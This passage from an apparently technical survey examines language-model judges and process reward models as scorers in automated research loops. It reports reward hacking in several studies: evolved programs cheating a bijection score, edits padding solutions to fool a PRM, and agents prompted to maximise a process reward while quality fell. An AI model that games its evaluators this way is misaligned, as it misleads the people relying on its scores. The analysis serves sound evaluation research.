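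Evolution also explains only part of the DevAI result. The best candidate in MADE's initial population already met 48.5% of the requirements, 8.6 points more than GPT-Pilot, and three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points. Over those rounds, the share of projects in which every requirement was met fell from 3.6% (two of DevAI's 55 projects) to 1.8% (one), below GPT-Pilot's 5.5% (three). These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that a loop can satisfy many more requirements without finishing more projects. MADE's fitness function gives no extra credit for meeting a project's last requirement.

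There is no similar comparison with MADE's initial population on InfoBench, where a single answer met every constraint 72% of the time. If four answers succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, and a good judge could pick it. The true figure would be lower because failures tend to repeat on the same hard instruction, but choosing among several answers might still account for much of the rise to 95%.

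Zhao and colleagues tested the value of written comments by passing only the numerical scores to the creator on MatPlotBench. The benchmark result dropped from 59.9 to 54.3, so the comments account for about two-fifths of the 13.7-point gain over a single answer. They did not test replacing the decomposition, the system's central idea, with a single overall grade from the judge, so its contribution remains unmeasured.

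### A judge alone, checked against hidden rewards

*JET* (Judge-Guided Evolution at Test Time; Teng, Cai and An, 2026) had a more convincing final check. Teng and colleagues evolved the program that surrounds a shopping agent and determines how the agent searches, remembers and reacts to errors. The agent worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase by how well it matches the customer's request. The researchers hid those scores during the evolutionary search. A language-model judge graded records of the agent's actions against a fixed rubric, and its average grade alone determined whether a new program replaced the current best one. After 40 rounds, the researchers looked up the true scores.

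The mean true reward rose from 0.31 with the unevolved program to 0.70, and it was also 0.70 on shopping tasks not used in the search. When the model that wrote the programs also graded them, the mean on the new tasks was 0.63. So a judge that never sees the true reward can still drive real improvement, at least over 40 rounds and on a task where the record shows what the agent bought.

The fixed-rubric judge's grades for single purchases were off by about 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the program it finally chose was on average only 0.008 worse than the best one the search had generated. Programs are compared by their average grade over many purchases, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error that affects both programs equally doesn't change their order.

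Teng and colleagues also tried a judge whose code and prompts a model had rewritten to predict the known scores of clothing purchases, an approach covered in a later section. The program found with this judge scored 0.78 on the tasks used in the search, against 0.70 with the fixed rubric. Most of this advantage must have come from generating better programs rather than picking better among them, because even the best program generated under the fixed rubric averaged only about 0.705. The judge influences which programs the search tries by commenting on programs and choosing which one to build on. Testing a judge on a fixed set of candidates would miss this effect.

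### Adding a judge's score to a program's score

Many problems are partly measurable, so a program could score the measurable part and a language-model judge could score the rest. Brown, He and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, using OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. A bijection is a rule that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, with none left over. Mathematicians value bijections that explain why two sets have the same size. The sets they studied included Dyck paths, which are staircase paths across a grid that never cross its diagonal.

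For small sets, the program score was the average of three fractions: the share of the target set that the rule reached, the share of its outputs that were distinct, and the share of its outputs that belonged to the target set. For example, a rule that sends 14 paths to 13 of 14 permitted targets, with one repeat, scores (13/14 + 13/14 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.95.

A program can get a perfect 1.0 by listing both sets and pairing their items in order, which gives a bijection but explains nothing. Brown and colleagues saw candidates do this, so they added a language-model judge to give 0 to programs that cheat this way, check whether the code matched its description, and reward simple rules that reveal a common structure. A candidate's fitness was a weighted average of the program score and the judge's scores, and the judge's comments went into the next prompt.

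When the judge graded the same program repeatedly, its scores spanned the entire possible range. This inconsistency made it hard to choose how much weight to give the scores. With too little weight, pathological programs survived, and with too much, random high scores interfered with the search.

Suppose the fitness is F = (1 − w)P + wJ, where P is the program score, J is the judge's score and w is the judge's weight. The three candidates below are invented. The "fair" J is the score a consistent judge would give, and the "drawn" J is the score a noisy judge happened to give this time.

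| Candidate | P | Fair J | Drawn J | F with fair J, w = 0.5 | F with drawn J, w = 0.1 | F with drawn J, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising rule, not quite right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Cheat that lists both sets | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| Convoluted, poor rule | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.75** |

With a consistent judge, any weight w above about 0.22 puts the promising rule first. No weight does so with the noisy scores, because the promising rule loses to the cheat whenever w is below 0.4 and to the poor rule whenever w is above 0.3. The judge's inconsistency causes this problem, so tuning the weight cannot solve it.

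OpenEvolve's archive can prolong the effect of a lucky score. It divides programs into cells by features such as complexity, and a new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. A poor program with a lucky score therefore stays until another program in its cell beats that score. Averaging several scores for each program would reduce the noise but require more model calls. A later section covers the statistics of selecting on noisy scores.

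Brown and colleagues suggest using the judge as a filter instead. In the table, a judge that only removes cheats would leave two candidates, and the program score would rank them correctly. A filter's mistakes are also easier to recover from in one respect, because the generator can often produce a wrongly rejected idea again. But the filter works only if it recognises the cheat. On an open problem about Dyck paths, one program searched through paths until it found one with the required property. It received a near-perfect evaluation, even though the judge had instructions and examples for detecting cheating. A mathematician would have rejected the program at once because it only ran a search and gave no rule.

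The judge was inconsistent, and the program score was too coarse. In one run, 26 different rules had only 10 distinct values for the share of the target set they reached. OpenEvolve found a known bijection for one problem after 60 iterations, but it failed on another for which GPT-5 had produced a known answer when asked directly, and it did not solve the open problem.

Brown and colleagues also tried to find combinatorial interpretations, or families of objects that a given formula counts. A program could check the counts, but the judge could not reliably assess whether an interpretation was interesting. Many candidates had long, promising descriptions that turned out to be meaningless when someone tried to build an example.

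These findings look quite different from MADE's. Zhao and colleagues had their judge score the same charts repeatedly at a high randomness setting. About 90% of the variation in single scores came from differences between charts, and the rest came from the judge scoring the same chart differently. The statistics they report imply a sample of about 15 charts. Splitting the judge's work into separate criteria may have helped, but Brown and colleagues did that too and still got erratic scores. A more likely explanation is that a judge can answer "does the chart have a title?" by looking at the picture, while "does this rule reveal a common structure?" is vague even when asked separately. Stable scores can also be inaccurate, because a judge may reward the same irrelevant feature every time.

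AlphaEvolve can use separate language-model calls to grade properties that are hard to capture in the evaluation code, such as simplicity, an example Novikov and colleagues give. It then either adds the grade to a candidate's other scores or discards candidates that fail the criterion. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores at once often improves results even on the one that matters, perhaps because programs that do well by different standards give the generator more varied examples. If so, a judge's grade could add useful variety even when it is a mediocre measure of merit.

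A mixed score also needs a held-out check. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a loop in which half the score comes from visible software tests and half from a judge, with a second set of tests kept hidden. The evaluator counts as having failed if a program scores at least 0.8 but fails the hidden tests. A program that passes every visible test needs only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8. All four candidate tasks proved unsuitable for the experiment because the generator solved one too easily and the hidden tests for the other three were too coarse to measure a gap.

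### A judge that only writes comments

If the judge only comments on candidates, a program can still select among them using a rule people can read. The judge then affects which candidates the generator produces but cannot get a bad one selected. AppliedScientist, a system that revises rejected research papers, comes close to this arrangement, but each revision builds on the last, with no program selecting among versions.

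*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI scientist on revising 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances. The AI scientist could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but had to keep the central idea. After each of five rounds, an AI reviewer reviewed and scored the new version without seeing earlier versions or scores. In the main experiment, the original human reviews guided the first round, and the AI reviewer's latest review guided each later round. In a control experiment, the AI scientist received the same general instruction to review its own work in every round. Scores rose much less in the control, which suggests that specific criticism helped.

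Because the same reviewer guided and scored the revisions, Vats and colleagues also had an outside system, Stanford Reviewer, score the main experiment. Each paper's best revision gained an average of 1.16 points from the guiding reviewer and 0.65 from Stanford Reviewer. The two use slightly different scales, so the difference is only a rough measure of how far the revisions catered to the guiding reviewer. Choosing the best of five noisy scores also inflates both gains. The gain from Stanford Reviewer is still evidence that some of the improvement was not specific to the guiding reviewer. It does not show that the comments caused the improvement, because Stanford Reviewer did not score the control.

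The revisions resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing experiments or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 about novelty or significance. The scientist was not allowed to change the central idea, which partly explains the difference. The difference also suggests that the reviewer did not drop complaints merely because other parts of the paper had improved.

### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

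The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, produces machine-learning papers, from the idea to the finished manuscript. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports the latest validation of the system's automated reviewer. The reviewer writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference, and a further model call, acting as area chair, combines them into a verdict.

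Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with real decisions at ICLR, another major conference. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees independently judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on accepted papers and the success rate on rejected papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
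|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they appeared after the model's training data ended. On these, the automated reviewer matches the human committee in balanced accuracy, but it errs more by accepting bad papers, while the committee errs more by rejecting good ones. The reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, which matters if a discovery loop uses its verdict to decide what to keep. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the reviewer would accept about 8 of them along with 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of its acceptances would be deserved, compared with 24% for the committee. A loop that ranks papers by score would depend less on the reviewer's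 acceptance threshold, so the relevant measure would be the AUC, which is 0.65 for both.

The reviewer's strictness has also changed between versions. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system, reported that the reviewer was 70% accurate on 500 ICLR papers when it ran on GPT-4o. But in an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. Ten papers are a small sample, but anyone who uses such a verdict as a filter would need to recalibrate it whenever the underlying model changes.

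The automated reviewer grades finished papers, while other model calls select among experiments along the way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the same work, describes these calls. GPT-4o picks which experiment to develop next, based on its results, how training went and the quality of its plots. At the end of each stage, a model selects the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next stage. A model that reads images can also mark an experiment as faulty because of its plots. The comparison with conference decisions does not measure how good these choices are, since picking a promising half-finished experiment is a different task from reviewing a paper.

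Lu and colleagues also had people judge the system's output, by submitting three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's.

### Tasks that remain untested

The best evidence for judge-driven evolution comes from tasks where the candidate, or a record of its behaviour, contains most of the information needed to score it. An image of a chart shows whether it has a title, and a shopping record shows what the agent bought. Machine-learning papers are harder to judge, but the scientist can run the missing experiments on a computer and include the results. Hypotheses about diseases or materials can depend on facts that nobody has measured, and none of these studies evolved such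 hypotheses using a judge and then tested the winners in a laboratory.

The searches were also short. MADE examined at most 16 candidates per task, AppliedScientist made five revisions per paper, and JET ran for 40 rounds, whereas AlphaEvolve can use thousands of samples per problem. A judge reliable enough to choose among 16 charts may have weaknesses that only a much longer search would reveal.

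## Process reward models that score each step

A process reward model (PRM) is a network trained to score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. The judges described so far mostly grade complete work, such as a hypothesis, a chart or a paper. In a long chain of reasoning, an early error can spoil everything after it, so a loop saves effort if it catches the error before the generator writes the rest. A discovery loop can use a PRM's scores to choose which partial solutions the generator continues.

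A PRM reads the problem and all the steps so far, and outputs a number for the latest step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, write this as

p(t) = PRM(Q, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

where Q is the problem, xₜ is the latest step and p(t) is the estimated probability that this step is correct. They make a PRM from an ordinary language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Other PRMs keep the ability to write. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score is the probability that the model gives to a marker meaning "no error". Some models also write out their reasons before the verdict, which *PRO-Step* (2026) values because the text says what is wrong with a step.

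### Labelling the steps

Training needs many steps already labeled y = 1 for correct or y = 0 for incorrect. The loss for a step is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. A score of p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the label is 1 but 2.30 when it is 0, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The PRM learns to predict whatever the labels measure, and the labels can come from people or from sampling.

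In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 steps from solutions to mathematics problems, which human annotators had marked good, neutral or bad. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a quicker procedure. Annotators read the question, a reference solution and the model's solution, and look for the first significant error, meaning a step with wrong reasoning or one that rules out the correct answer unless revised. Every step before the error counts as correct and the rest as incorrect. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that human labels are good but slow and expensive to collect, especially where annotators need expert knowledge.

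Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They took a solution up to a given step, had a language model finish it N times, and compared the N final answers with the known answer. This gives two possible labels:

- soft label = (number of continuations that reach the known answer) / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

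If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K (school word problems) and 270,000 to MATH (competition problems). They trained on the hard labels because those fit the usual training software.

Such a label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, so a faulty step can get a higher label than a valid one. If a step contains an error, one continuation in ten might still get the right answer because a later step repairs the damage or a second error cancels it. With eight continuations, the hard label for that step will be 1 about 57% of the time. A valid first step on a hard problem, where only one continuation in twenty succeeds, will get a hard label of 1 only 34% of the time. The faulty step would also have the higher soft label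 on average, at 0.10 against 0.05. The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, since a stronger model would recover from more errors and solve more hard problems.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition adds noise, but they found that a PRM trained with it was still useful. In their tests, each of three generators wrote 256 solutions per problem, and a reward model picked one of the 256. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM's picks were correct 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often than those of an outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions. The margin on GSM8K was 0.7 to 1.4 points, perhaps because its solutions need fewer steps.

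### Turning step scores into one score

To rank solutions, a loop has to combine each solution's step scores, and the method it uses can reverse the order. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and solution B has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. A ranks higher by mean score (0.73 to 0.70), but B ranks higher by minimum score (0.7 to 0.4).

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
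| Mean | 0.733 | 0.700 | A |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.700 | B |
| Product | 0.324 | 0.343 | B |

Averaging the step scores lets two good steps make up for a doubtful one, which suits an essay better than a proof. Wang and colleagues use the minimum, so a solution gets the score of its worst step, but one wrongly low score can then give a correct solution a low score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* uses the product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. However, the product falls as solutions get longer. Ten steps at 0.9 give 0.35, barely more than three steps at 0.7.

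Multiplying the scores makes less sense when the labels come from continuations. Each score is then already a forecast about the final answer, so the product counts the same risk several times. A's scores would mean that its prospects were good until the third step, when they dropped to 0.4. The latest score is based on all the steps so far, so it would be the natural one to use.

### Search guided by a PRM

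In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n complete solutions before the PRM scores any of them, and the loop keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the PRM throughout. With a budget of 16 partial solutions, the generator might write 16 versions of the first step. The PRM scores them and the loop keeps the best four, which form the beam. The generator then writes four possible next steps for each, making 16 again, and the loop keeps the best four of those. This continues until the solutions are complete, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer.

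Pruning saves the cost of finishing poor attempts, but it is final. If the PRM ranks the only workable start fifth, beam search deletes it and cannot get it back, while best-of-n would have finished it. Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches that it has neglected. It chooses the next step with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the estimated value of the step, N is the number of visits to the point before it, n is the number of visits to the step itself, and c sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Chen and colleagues found tree search the most accurate method when computing was plentiful, and best-of-n the best when time was short.

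Early work showed that PRM-guided search doesn't suit every problem. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the best way to use extra computing depends on the problem's difficulty. By choosing the method to fit each problem, they used computing more than four times as efficiently as best-of-n. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. With a well-chosen method, a one-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

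### How scoring errors accumulate

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse why guided search can do worse than best-of-n. The problem is over-optimisation, selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality levels off or falls. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps only the top-scoring partial solution fails as soon as a non-viable one outscores every viable one.

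More dead ends make this more likely. Suppose random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a viable partial solution should score 2 points higher than any dead end. The viable solution loses to a single dead end about 8% of the time. Against 15 dead ends it loses about 40% of the time, because only one of them needs a lucky score. A PRM therefore can't easily make up for a weak generator, which produces few viable options and many dead ends.

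The risk also accumulates with depth. If a search has a 5% chance of losing the viable path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still being on it after 20 steps. Joo and Klabjan assume that errors are largest early on, when the answer is far away. Under that assumption, the search's least reliable choices are also the ones that affect the most later work. A wider beam helps, because a beam of four loses the path only if at least four dead ends outscore every viable option. Joo and Klabjan treat random errors as independent and deal separately with errors that similar solutions share.

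Their remedy, maximin search, chooses a varied beam. Instead of simply keeping the highest scores, it picks the set of partial solutions that maximises

(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities),

where the second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of the text. B reflects how wrong the scores might be. When the true scores are unknown, Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

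Suppose the search must keep two of three partial solutions. Two are almost identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, while the third takes an unrelated approach and scores 0.75. With B at 0.3, the near-identical pair is worth 1.78 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.18. The 0.90 and 0.75 solutions together are worth 1.65 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.23, so maximin search keeps those. If the PRM has overrated one of the near-copies, it has probably overrated the other too, so including the unrelated solution reduces the risk that both solutions kept are overrated. This protection would be weaker if the PRM rewarded a feature that otherwise different solutions share, such as a confident tone.

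Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and the PRM Skywork o1-PRM-1.5B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. Each method had a budget of 16 or 64 parallel solutions. The accuracies on MATH-500 were:

| Generator and budget | Best-of-n | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
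|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Across all 16 combinations of generator, test set and budget, ordinary guided beam search beat best-of-n in five, tied in two and lost in nine, so scoring every step often brought no benefit over scoring complete solutions. Guided beam search did better with 64 solutions than with 16 in all eight comparisons, perhaps because the larger budget also widened the beam from 4 to 16. The results fit the theoretical concern about narrow beams, but no budget tested was large enough to make performance decline.

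On GSM8K and MATH-500, maximin search changed the accuracy of guided beam search by between −0.2 and +4.4 points. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35%, but the accuracies they list give averages of about 3% to 28%. Much of the average gain comes from AIME, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% is about two more problems out of 30. Maximin search seems to improve accuracy while adding only about 0.3% to the running time at the smaller budget, but the gain is modest on the test sets that are large enough to measure it well.

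According to Joo and Klabjan, Cinquin and colleagues reported in 2025 that PRM-guided tree search can also do worse than best-of-n, and that the gap widens as the search gets deeper or the problems differ more from the training data. Chen and colleagues' good results with tree search may therefore depend on how well their PRM matched their problems.

### Searching for solutions that fool a PRM

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) looked for weaknesses in a process reward model (PRM). They started from correct solutions, changed each one so that its final answer was wrong, and counted an exploit whenever the PRM's overall score went up. Their search kept the most successful edit for each of the 25 combinations of five edit types and five strengths. The edits included adding confident conclusions and inserting extra "verification" steps.

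The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The larger GSM8K test started with 120 solutions, and the search tried 45 edits on each of the 107 whose original answers passed the correctness check. It found 44 exploits when the overall score was the mean of the step scores, but only one when it was the minimum. The 44 exploits were spread across 18 problems. The largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1, though only four problems had an exploit that raised it by more than 0.1.

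Most of the successful edits were padding. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone adds m steps with a mean score of u, the overall mean changes by

m/(k + m) × (u − r).

Solution B has three steps that each score 0.7. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises its mean by 4/7 × 0.25 = 0.14, to 0.84. The added steps can be harmless restatements. In a control experiment, the search found 47 exploits using edits that contained no deceptive argument, and all 47 came from padding. Adding steps can never raise the minimum score, but rewriting the lowest-scoring step can.

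Using the minimum did not solve the problem on harder questions. In a test on 82 MATH-500 solutions, the search found 41 exploits under the mean and 19 under the minimum, though the largest score gain was 0.232 under the mean and 0.020 under the minimum. In a second PRM, from RLHFlow, the search found hundreds of exploits under both rules, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. A gain that small would matter only when two solutions had almost equal scores.

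These tests used edited versions of finished solutions, so they don't show whether a generator would discover padding on its own. A search that ranks solutions by their mean step score would still favour padding. Joo and Klabjan's search ranks partial solutions this way, although with a different PRM. Training a generator on PRM scores creates a similar incentive. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that generators trained directly on these scores can learn to exploit systematic faults in the PRM without reasoning any better.

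### What the stress tests can certify

Shihab and Afrin also tried to repair the Qwen PRM by training it briefly on exploits from half of the problems, then attacked it again on the other 54. The search had found exploits for eight of these problems before the repair, and found them for two to four afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, still more than half its original size. The repaired PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Training on randomly chosen exploits worked at least as well as training on those from the archive.

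The share of repaired cells is an incomplete measure of safety because it does not limit the worst attack. If the repaired cells have a guaranteed limit on how far an attack can raise the score, and nothing gets worse elsewhere, the share does limit how many cells are still dangerous and how dangerous a cell is on average. Shihab and Afrin showed this in a simulation of 576 cells with known severities, the worst of which started at 1. After repairs to 96% of the cells, the average severity could be no more than about 0.04, but the worst remaining cell still had a severity of 0.62. The low average would give little protection against a search that finds that cell.

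Bounding the worst case requires knowing how far untested attacks can be from tested ones. If every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no tested attack has severity above ε, then no attack can have severity above ε + L × r. With ε at 0.02, L at 2 and r at 0.1, the limit would be 0.22. For attacks written in ordinary language, nobody knows L or r. The real tests use a grid of five edit types at five strengths, which does not cover every way to write a bad argument. They can find faults and measure improvement against known attacks, but they cannot guarantee that a PRM is safe from other attacks.

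### When the process reward comes from programs

A score for good process can also go wrong without a learned judge. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, built a test environment in which language-model agents train models to predict values from tables of data. Programs check each stage of the work, for example for leaked test data or results that nobody could reproduce. The process reward starts from

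w = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × plan + 0.30 × code quality,

and the environment then subtracts penalties for poor practice, up to 60% of w. A serious violation, such as training on the target answers, sets the reward for that step to zero. The final quality measure comes from a separate hidden test on which 0 matches a trivial baseline and 1 matches a reference solution.

In the standard set-up, the agents averaged a reward of 0.600 and a hidden-test quality of 0.754. When a prompt told them to maximise the reward without revealing the criteria, the reward rose by 0.003 and quality fell by 0.050. When the prompt also named the public criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. Performance accounts for over half of the reward, so a drop in quality should have lowered the reward. The agents probably offset this by satisfying more of the process checks.

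In a harsher test with 120 runs, a prompt told agents to treat the reward as their only goal and deliberately not solve the task. Their reward fell by 0.027 and their quality by 0.083, and they committed no serious violations. Programmed checks resisted this attack fairly well, although prompting applies much less pressure than thousands of rounds of selection would. Even in normal use, reward correlated only weakly with hidden-test results, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3 within tasks. Tsymbalov and colleagues conclude that the reward can help agents correct their work but should not replace the hidden test.

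### Steps without a known answer

Labels from continuations require a known answer, which an open research problem does not have. A discovery loop would have to train its PRM on solved problems and hope that the scores carry over, as they sometimes do. Chen and colleagues used PRMs to choose among eight programs written by a 7-billion-parameter coding model. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, a PRM trained on mathematics raised accuracy from 14.2% to 22.6%, while one trained on code raised it to 18.7%.

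Transfer to the use of software tools was much worse. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the correct action from two options at 984 points in such tasks. Many PRMs trained on mathematics or web browsing struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. PRMs trained on tool use by imitating labelled examples did better on familiar tasks, but their accuracy fell by a relative 20.4% and 13.6% on unfamiliar ones. A version trained by reinforcement learning still improved on both. Mathematics and code have more in common with each other than with laboratory work, so success at judging code is weak evidence that PRMs can judge steps in an experiment.

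Researchers have begun to build PRMs for science and medicine. *BioPRM* (2026) describes one that judges every step of a biological protocol, identifies the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. In such fields, a step can follow logically from the previous one and still rely on a false claim. *PRO-Step* addresses a similar problem in tasks that combine reasoning with document searches. It trains its PRM to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved text supports it.

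### The case for supervising process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the AI safety argument that it is better to supervise how a system works than what it achieves. They were at Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. Ought defines a process-based system as one that people build from understandable subtasks, with direct supervision of its reasoning steps. An outcome-based system is optimised as a whole, and people supervise only its final results.

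Supervising process has two proposed advantages over supervising results. In the near term, it could help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where results arrive too late to learn from or never arrive. In the longer term, it removes a reason to cheat. Any measure of results is an imperfect proxy, and a capable system optimised on it will eventually raise the measure by whatever means are easiest, even tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead approve each step because they can see why it is sound, the system gains nothing by inflating the result.

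A PRM trained on human labels gets part of this protection, since annotators can reject a step for bad reasoning. But the PRM only approximates their judgement, and search can exploit its errors. The annotators in *AutoPRM*'s procedure also see a reference solution and consider whether the correct answer is still reachable, so their labels partly depend on outcomes.

The argument mostly does not apply to a PRM whose labels come from continuations. Such a PRM applies outcome supervision to individual steps, because it rates a step highly if similar steps tended to end well, for whatever reason. Suppose one were trained on research projects, with publication as the successful outcome. If deleting inconvenient data points often led to publication, the PRM would learn to score that step highly. A person reading the step would object, but the training labels would not reflect that objection. Such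 a PRM also doesn't offer the near-term benefit, because it needs recorded outcomes and the tasks in question lack them.

*The spectrum* (Ought, 2022) describes an intermediate arrangement close to PRM-guided search. A system that advises on business decisions imitates actions that people chose because they looked good in advance, and an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among those that look about equally good. Human judgement therefore limits what the predictor can choose. A generator trained on human writing limits a PRM in a similar but weaker way. Most of its steps will look like something a person might write, but nobody checks that each step is acceptable before the PRM ranks it.

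How much this matters depends on how people measure the outcome. In Math-Shepherd, success means matching a known answer to a mathematics problem, and a continuation cannot alter that answer. A step can be lucky or poorly reasoned, but there is no sensor or institution for it to corrupt. Ought's concern becomes more serious when the outcome is a reviewer's verdict, sales or citations. A later section covers whether a scorer that forecasts results reintroduces planning for outcomes into the loop.

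Developers have an incentive to use these labels because they are cheaper. Ought expected strong pressure to tune the parts of a system for one overall measure, even though the parts then lose their separate meaning. Replacing human annotators with sampled continuations is a small example. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned PRMs bring back the "gameability and opacity" that programmed checks of final answers had removed, and instead uses programmed checks on the steps themselves. This is closer to what Ought had in mind, since people can read why a step was rejected, but it works only for requirements that can be written as code.

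## How well learned judges match experts and results

Researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with known correct answers, expert opinions, or the results of later experiments. A judge may do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the comparison is specified. The studies below all used candidates that no search had tuned to raise a judge's score. Accuracy can fall once a loop selects on that score, which the next section covers.

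### Questions with a known answer

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026. One of their test sets, JudgeBench, checks whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right on 67% of items, GPT-5.4 on 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96% each. The team switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those judges might do better in normal use.

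MT-Bench measures how often a judge picks whichever of two answers human experts preferred, and all 21 models scored between 79% and 85% on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-4o by only 2 points there, but by 30 on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. Judges have become much better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at predicting what people prefer. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, which probably limits how well any judge can predict them.

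Raw agreement also includes luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If a judge agrees with experts on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.70. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement. But their raw figure also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and these probably explain part of the gap. A judge in a tournament without draws has to name a winner even when experts see no difference.

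### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

Co-Scientist's developers had expert ratings for only 11 research goals. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on a much larger scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, some factual background and its hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

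Each author received five clearly different proposals based on their own paper. After passing a test on the rating criteria, they rated each proposal from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part (about 6%), and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents closely resembled non-respondents in seniority, productivity and research topic.

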